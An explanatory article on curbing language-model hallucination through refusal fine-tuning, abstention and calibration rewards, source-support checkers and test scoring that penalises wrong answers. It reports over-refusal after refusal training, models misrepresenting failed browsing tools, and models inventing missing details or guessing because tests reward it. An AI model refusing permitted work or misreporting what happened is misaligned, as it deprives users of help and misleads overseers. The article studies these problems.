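Reinforcement learning affects some measures of confidence more than others. OpenAI used it to train o1-preview to reason before answering, yet on SimpleQA, how often the model gave an answer when asked the same question repeatedly still matched accuracy better than its stated confidence percentages did.

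Training a model for accuracy alone can also make repeated sampling less effective. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled several replies from a small Llama model and returned the most common one, counting "I don't know" as a possible reply. Before further training, drawing more samples reduced the share of wrong answers and raised the shares of right answers and abstentions. After they trained the model for accuracy alone, by fine-tuning or with a right-or-wrong reward, it almost never abstained, however many samples they drew. With many samples, it could give more wrong answers than it had before this training.

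### Fine-tuning on refusals

The simplest way to teach abstention is to show the model examples of it. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company made such examples for Llama 3. The developers had the model write a factual question about a snippet of its training text, then answer the question several times without help. Llama 3 scored each answer for correctness against the snippet and, separately, for how informative it was. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal for that question, and the developers added it to the training data.

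This procedure uses repeated sampling to make training data, and the finished model still gives the user one answer. The snippet also provides a reference answer, which a sampling-based detector lacks, so the procedure produces a refusal even when Llama 3 gives the same wrong answer every time.

Meta describes the goal as making the model "know what it knows" rather than adding knowledge. Because the training text contains errors, the company also collected a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. The report's account of the procedure does not give the number of samples or how much errors fell as a result.

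Published experiments show how refusal fine-tuning can go wrong. As a baseline for their own method, Wei and colleagues reimplemented R-Tuning, an earlier refusal fine-tuning technique. They drew 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. If a model gets a question right once in a hundred tries, it has about a 92 percent chance of giving at least one right answer in 256 samples. The model then learns to answer that question, although its answers are nearly always wrong.

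The same model, fine-tuned on factual questions from CRAG, also refused far too often on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The original model had answered 83 percent of them correctly. After refusal fine-tuning, it abstained on 91 percent and answered only 2 percent correctly. Wrong answers fell from 16 to 6 percent, so a developer who looked only at the error rate would have seen an improvement.

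Fine-tuning can also damage the abilities the model is supposed to assess. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six Qwen and OLMo models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They labelled each problem by having the original model try it five times. Models fine-tuned to output only the label kept on average 34 percent of their original performance in maths and 20 percent in science. Because the labels describe what the original model could do, they are no longer reliable for a model that has lost most of its ability to solve problems.

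Other forms of fine-tuning did less harm. Models trained to write a reason before the decision kept 83 to 91 percent of their performance on average. Changes meant to protect existing abilities, such as mixing ordinary problems into the training, reduced the loss further. Refusal fine-tuning is therefore workable, but developers need to check how it affects the model's other abilities.

### Rewarding abstention

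Reinforcement learning can teach abstention if the reward distinguishes it from a wrong answer. TruthRL awards +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average. This is positive only if *p* is above one half. The correctness threshold, the probability above which answering scores better than abstaining, is therefore 50 percent. A developer can move it by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, so a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75 percent and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 25 percent.

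The model is never given *p*. It produces a group of replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Replies that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward scores both −1, so it favours neither. The three-outcome reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so it favours the abstention. When a group contains more right answers than wrong ones, its average is above 0, and the abstention becomes less likely.

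Wei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained models on CRAG and tested them on it and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model without access to documents, averaged over the four sets. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. All figures are rounded percentages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
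|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | −50.3 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 |
| Three-outcome reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |

Models trained with refusal fine-tuning and with the three-outcome reward abstained almost equally often. But the model trained with the three-outcome reward answered 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 13 points fewer incorrectly, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain. Compared with the untrained model, it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, and its accuracy was about one point lower.

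The improvement carried over to questions from other sources. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, wrong answers fell from 49 to 31 percent while right answers stayed at 44 percent. On GSM8K, where refusal fine-tuning had failed badly, the model abstained on under 3 percent of the problems and got 85 percent right, slightly more than before training.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more right answers. They fell from 23 to 19 percent, while its wrong answers fell from 61 to 13 percent. On the hardest set, whose questions require several steps, right answers fell from 8 to 4 percent. Some over-refusal remained.

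The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving the Llama model retrieved documents. On CRAG, a penalty of 0.5 led to 15 percent abstentions and 27 percent wrong answers, while a reward of 0.5 led to 34 and 16 percent. The neutral reward of 0 led to 24 and 19 percent and had the best net score, partly because abstentions also count as 0 in that score. If each abstention counted as half a point instead, the model trained with the positive reward would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the neutral one. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer in the intended use.

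Wei and colleagues also tried a more elaborate reward that gave +1 for abstaining on questions marked in advance as ones the model could not answer. The net score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which become outdated as training changes what the model can answer.

Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding their models for correctly predicting whether they could solve a problem. On average, the models lost none of their original performance in maths or science. In one maths test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made these predictions before writing any answer, about as well as self-consistency or semantic entropy did with five sampled answers. However, a maths problem counted as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard 67 percent of the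 time, so a problem could count as solvable even when a single answer was likely to be wrong. For the 14-billion-parameter model in science, two forms of fine-tuning also gave slightly better predictions than reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A stated probability is more informative than an abstention, which shows only that the model's confidence was too low. Given a probability, each user can decide whether 70 percent is enough. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

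If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating the confidence. It is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the highest average reward for a given answer is *p*². If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60 percent, 0.27 for stating 90 percent, and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

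Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns at most 0.09 on average. A reward based only on the confidence penalty would remove this incentive. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, stated with 60 percent confidence, would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0 confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding only calibration had this weakness.

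The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, also rewards honest probabilities. But if it replaced the squared error in this reward, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right would get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The squared error avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1.

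For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They tested the trained models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. To compute the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and took the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

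| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets: right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
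| Six other datasets: same, with separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other datasets: calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The separate classifier, a model of the same size trained to predict whether an answer was right, did almost as well on HotpotQA. However, its AUROC fell further on the unfamiliar datasets, and it required running a second large model.

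An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. If a model states 80 percent confidence and is right 59 percent of the time, many users would be better off without the number. The AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, so the stated confidence still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as before. An operator with some graded answers from the new field could use them to recalibrate the stated confidence.

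Training on maths problems gave weaker results. The calibration reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC of 0.67 was below the classifier's 0.78. When the team showed the model 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty before this training, the AUROC rose to 0.78. But that model's accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8 percent before any training to 43.8 percent.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the calibration reward. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. Its replies averaged 113 tokens without the analysis and 249 with it, compared with 92 after ordinary training.

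If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model states for different answers should also not add up to more than 100 percent. On HotpotQA, the totals stayed close to 100 percent after training with the calibration reward. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 100 percent, so the model was too confident in answers that contradicted each other. Someone who sees a single reply with a confidence of 80 percent cannot detect this, but another sample might reveal it.

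The two approaches can be combined. Across seven datasets, a majority vote that weighted each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote, so the trained confidence contained information that the frequency of the answers did not.

Software cannot check every kind of answer, so this reward cannot be used in all of a chatbot's training. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) instead adds stated confidence to the training of the model that assigns rewards.

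### When internal uncertainty does not reach the answer

Training a model to abstain assumes that the model contains some usable sign of when it lacks an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that no model could answer properly, because the answer is unknown or missing from the supplied text. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the score of the most likely word to begin an answer with the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention.

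The gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small share of each model's components. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering. Those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did, and it cut mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

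This supports training, since the models had more information about whether to answer than their behaviour showed. But an unanswerable question differs from one whose answer the model hasn't learned. A missing paragraph or a false premise may be detectable from the prompt's wording, whereas a question about an obscure person's birthday looks much like one about a famous person's.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues from experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a model repeating a common misconception will be in much the same internal state as when it recalls a fact. Refusal training can still cover the misconceptions that developers find and label, but it may not generalize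 to others.

### What companies want and what they confirm

AI companies say they want models to admit uncertainty. In a 2025 article on why language models hallucinate, OpenAI wrote that errors are worse than abstentions. It cited its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, as preferring an expression of uncertainty to confident information that may be wrong. The three-outcome reward likewise ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

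However, the Model Spec describes a goal, not a training method. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and write that OpenAI keeps refining its systems to bring them closer to this goal.

Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Anthropic was studying the subject because honest AI systems must be able to evaluate their confidence in their own knowledge and reasoning. Their ultimate goal was to train models to express calibrated confidence in long replies. Their paper reports experiments on research models and does not describe how Anthropic trains its products.

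Meta's account of Llama 3 is more specific because it describes data used to train models that Meta released. The GPT-5 System Card also confirms that OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access, some search tools returned errors, and some questions referred to a missing image. These rewards teach a model to report an obstacle, which is a different skill from recognizing that it does not know a person's birthday. OpenAI also reports in the card that it trained the models to hallucinate less on factual questions without search, but it does not describe how.

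OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "concealed uncertainty" among the unwanted behaviours that the company looks for in simulated ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI forecasts a 10 percent reduction from GPT-5.5. The card's section on training mentions reinforcement learning for reasoning but no reward for abstaining or for calibrated confidence, though OpenAI may use such rewards without publishing them. TruthRL and the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues were tested on models far weaker than current commercial ones, and neither paper reports that a company has used its method in a released product.

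## The case for checking answers against sources

Looking a fact up often supplies the right answer, whereas a detector can only warn the user that an answer is doubtful, and a model trained to abstain can only decline to give one. If a model has seen too little about a person to know their birthday, more samples will not reveal it, but a reliable page that lists it will. The user can also read that page to check the answer, which a stated confidence of 70 percent does not allow. A source can also correct an error that the model would repeat in every sample.

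The sampling experiments offer some support for this view. The models that Farquhar and colleagues tested made few mistakes when given the relevant passages, and the best SelfCheckGPT variant did better with a real Wikipedia article than with 20 samples.

### From a question to a cited answer

Tying an answer to documents that a reader can check is called grounding. Most systems do it by retrieval, which means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt. Suppose a user asks what a British passport costs:

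1. The model writes a search query, such as "UK adult passport fee 2026".
2. A search engine returns matching pages, and software picks out the most relevant passages.
3. The software adds these passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them.
4. The model cites the page behind each statement.

Retrieved passages let the answer include facts newer than the model's training text. But the model still writes the answer by ordinary text generation, so the passages make the right words more probable without guaranteeing them. A citation alone also doesn't prove that the cited page supports the sentence next to it.

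According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, ChatGPT has browsing switched on by default, but many requests from other companies' software do not use it. OpenAI therefore trained the models both to browse well and to make fewer errors when answering from memory. Developers can add web search to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did in *HalluHard*, a test of long conversations.

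A model that decides when to search can wrongly treat a question as one it can answer from memory. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and research papers but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. They suspect that obscure items appear just often enough in the training text to encourage a guess. A search would help most with these obscure items, so a system that relies on search still benefits from a good measure of the model's uncertainty.

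### Checking whether the source supports the answer

A support checker is a separate program that runs after the model has written its answer. It checks whether the retrieved passages support each claim, contradict it or do neither. Semantic entropy uses the same entailment test to group answers, but it compares answers with each other instead of with a source.

Comparing two texts is easier than answering a question, so a small model can do it. According to *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, an overview of the research, a 2024 checker called MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 at fact-checking for one four-hundredth of the cost.

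HaluGate is a support checker whose workings are public. *Token-Level Truth*, from the project behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, illustrates the problem with a question about the Eiffel Tower. A lookup tool correctly reports that the tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres.

HaluGate first uses a small classifier to check whether the user's prompt is a factual question. Requests for a poem or for help with code skip the remaining steps. For a factual question, a second small model reads the tool's data, the question and the answer, and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. A third model then compares each stretch of text marked unsupported with the data. If the data contradict it, HaluGate reports an error. If they neither confirm nor contradict it, HaluGate reports that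 it could not verify the claim. If they support it, HaluGate drops the flag. The operator can block the answer, add a warning or just log the result.

The full check typically adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases, to a reply that takes 5 to 30 seconds to generate. It takes longer on long sources. With 16,000 tokens of context, the token-marking step alone takes about 365 milliseconds. vLLM estimates that asking GPT-4 to judge the answer instead takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per request.

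HaluGate's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. On its own, the token-marking model misses nearly half of the unsupported text, and about a third of its flags are false alarms. The third model removes some of these false alarms but cannot recover text that the token-marking model missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole system, so it is hard to tell how much an operator could rely on HaluGate.

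When no tool or search has supplied data to compare an answer with, HaluGate labels the answer "unverified", whether it is right or wrong. It therefore can't check the answer to a closed-book question about an obscure birthday, the kind of case on which sampling-based detectors do best.

### Error rates with and without search

Search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly without web access, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 percent for the same model with it. About 3 percent of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is almost no room left for improvement. However, SimpleQA suits search unusually well because every question has one short answer that does not change over time.

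Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims throughout. In each subject except programming, the team used 100 opening questions and sampled up to five claims from every reply. An automated judge then looked for each cited source and read its full text where possible, including PDF files. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. A programming reply counted as a hallucination if it used a nonexistent package or function.

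The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated replies in programming, for the two models that the team tested both ways.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
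| Same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering did help on legal cases, lowering its rate from 46.4 to 33.5 percent.

The rates without search probably overstate how often the models made false claims, because a model without search has to cite from memory, and a true statement with an invented reference counts as a hallucination. Some of the benefit of search therefore comes from letting the model copy a real reference. The judge also makes mistakes. In 88 percent of cases, its verdict on whether a source supported a claim matched the agreed verdict of two human annotators, while the annotators matched each other in 92.5 percent. Both companies have since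 released much stronger models.

Everyday requests produce far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5's release, covers prompts typical of ChatGPT use. With browsing on, 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims were wrong, and 4.8 percent of its replies contained at least one major error. For o3, the model it replaced, the figures were 12.7 and 22.0 percent. A model with web access graded the replies, and human reviewers agreed with its grades 75 percent of the time.

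On three sets of open-ended questions, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether browsing was on or off. Both models could browse, so access to search does not explain the gap. Better models and better sources both reduce errors, and improving one does not remove the need for the other.

Search also narrows the differences between companies' models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores from Google's FACTS tests. On questions without search, Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6 percent right, GPT-5 55.8 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4 percent. On questions with search, the same models scored 73.2, 77.7 and 83.8 percent. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search.

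The newest company figures are lower but harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent later the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies. The reported rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also lowered, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of the available model's performance, and it kept revising the figure. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in both versions, but Sol's rate goes from about three times Astra's to almost five times. A single rate per model also doesn't show how much search contributed.

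### When the search fails or the model misreads the source

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but they argue that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search does not produce a confident answer. They add that search does not necessarily help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

OpenAI disabled its models' browsing tool, or made it return errors, and measured how often the models misrepresented what had happened. The rate was 61 percent for o3 and 11 percent for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that it could not complete such tasks. An assistant with search therefore needs some of the same abstention training as one without it.

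A search can also return a page that lacks the needed fact. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a small test from September 2026 by an online marketplace for AI agents. Its operators gave 16 models web pages and asked for particular details, such as a product's current price. Some pages lacked the detail but had something similar, such as an old price. The models filled in the missing detail 70.7 percent of the time. That share fell to 20.2 percent when the instructions told them to leave absent details blank and not to guess. With that instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash made up 1 of 36 missing details and Solar Pro 4 made up 19. Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

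A model may misreport a fact even when it has been given a text that states it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant text still frequently contradict it or add unsupported claims. HalluHard measures invented references separately from misreported ones. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2.

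In one error, the model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when its designers required answers that stay the same. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed this. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models being unable to open PDF files from the search results. Between 3 and 20 percent of the faulty references in a first reply appeared again later in the conversation.

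The source may also be wrong, out of date or about a slightly different case. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes gave old rules or figures as current. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A real web page could support either kind of answer, and a support checker given that page would approve it.

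### Errors that each method misses

Support checkers test whether an answer agrees with a text, and sampling-based detectors test whether it agrees with the model's other answers. Neither compares it directly with the facts. Suppose a museum closes at 8 pm on Fridays and a user asks for the closing time:

| What happens | Sampling-based detector | Support checker |
|---|---|---|
| The page gives 8 pm, but the model writes 5 pm every time | Misses the error | Flags it |
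| The page is out of date and gives 5 pm, and the model repeats it | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| The search finds nothing, and the model guesses a new time on each draw | Flags it | Has no source to check |
| The page omits Fridays, but the model remembers 8 pm every time | Accepts the right answer | Flags the right answer |

Retrieval makes agreement between samples weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If every sample starts from the same passage, the answers will tend to agree even if the passage is wrong. Disagreement would still be informative, since it would suggest that the passage is ambiguous or does not contain the answer. Running a fresh search for each sample might bring up sources that contradict each other, but it would require several searches per question.

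An operator could use both methods without running both on every answer. HaluGate already labels the factual questions for which it has no source, and a sampling-based detector can still give some warning on those. When a source is available, the support checker is the better first test because it needs only one answer and can point to the words the source does not support. Both methods would miss the out-of-date museum page, and catching it requires a second, independent source.

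## The case that scoring rules reward guessing

Adding a detector to a product, or training a model to abstain, usually lowers the model's test scores. Both methods withhold some correct answers, and most tests give no credit for withholding wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech posted the paper as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Its new title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (repeated in a notice on Georgia Tech's website), sums up the argument. The *Nature* version includes an experiment with a simple sampling-based detector, so it is also relevant to why a company might not want such a detector.

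### Facts that appear once in the training text

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. To explain why it leads to false statements, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. A language model can be used as such a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. If the judge makes mistakes, the model gives too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements.

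No judge can do well on facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the training text leaves out the date, nothing else in the text can supply it. Kalai and colleagues use the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much the text leaves out. This method is due to Alan Turing and also underlies McCabe and colleagues' correction to semantic entropy. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The birthdays it gets wrong need not be the ones that appeared once, because those are only used to estimate how many the text leaves out.

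In full, the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for a birthday). *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a hundred million examples about birthdays, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability, assuming that the text contains no errors and that each question has one right answer, picked at random.

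The last term, *δ*, allows a model to avoid hallucinating if it is badly calibrated. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of the text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, so Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate. They do not consider hallucinations inevitable in a finished model, because later training could teach it to abstain. The rest of their argument concerns why that training often falls short.

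### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, as under the right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing, however small its chance of being right. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues explain in their article for OpenAI's website that, over thousands of questions, these small gains put a model that guesses ahead of one that abstains when unsure.

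Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the other 30. A second model is identical except that it guesses on those 30 and gets 3 right. The second model scores 73 points to the first model's 70, and its 27 false statements have no effect on its score.

Researchers have already published many tests that measure hallucination separately, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that more would help. They compare hallucination to a model's habit of opening too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with one dedicated test, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining loses points on every test that counts only right answers, so a developer who improves the hallucination score may see the other scores fall.

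### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

A test can remove the advantage of guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, an abstention scores 0 and the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

on average. This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the correctness threshold *t*. Solving for the penalty gives

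*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last column of the table shows a model's average score for an answer that has a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Correctness threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code for the *Nature* article, lists penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

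Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had a correct-answer rate 2 percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but its wrong-answer rate was 49 points higher. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The models would tie at a penalty of 2/49, or about 0.04 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the instructions, which makes the scoring rubric open. Some exams for people have set a precedent. Earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions, and India's JEE does the same or has done so in the past. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm differs between users and tasks, and developers are unlikely to agree on one figure. Even an arbitrary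 penalty is fair if the instructions state it.

An open rubric also lets one model do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated figure. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues want to add these instructions to established tests such as SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, because developers can ignore a new hallucination test more easily than one that everyone already reports.

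### Ten influential tests

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests that prominent leaderboards (public rankings of models) used in June 2025. Eight came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining.

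| What the model must produce | Tests | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| A choice or a short answer | BBH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| A maths answer | Omni-MATH, the hardest part of MATH | None |
| Text that follows exact instructions | IFEval | None |
| A software fix | SWE-bench | None |
| A reply to a real user's request | WildBench | Partial |

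WildBench, the exception, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Under the rating instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The tests differ in how strongly they reward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which finds the same kind of grading in four other widely used tests, notes that a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. A model that knows nothing should therefore still guess. When a model has to write its own answer or program, a blind guess earns almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

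The review doesn't measure how much each test influences developers, but Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI publications included results from these tests, so the companies considered them worth publishing. The review also covers the tests at only one point in time. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and some leaderboards now penalize errors.

### Two answers and a consistency check

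The *Nature* experiment measured how a sampling-based detector affects a model's test score. It used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, whose grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A ranking by accuracy doesn't account for abstentions. According to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, who designed the test, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those on which it lacks confidence.

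The experiment tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 in the article but as GPT-5.2 in the guide to the code. Each model answered every question once as a baseline. For the consistency check, it answered twice, and the system replaced the answers with "I don't know" if they were judged to disagree. GPT-4.1 graded the results using SimpleQA's grading instructions. The whole experiment, including the runs with open rubrics, cost less than $2,800.

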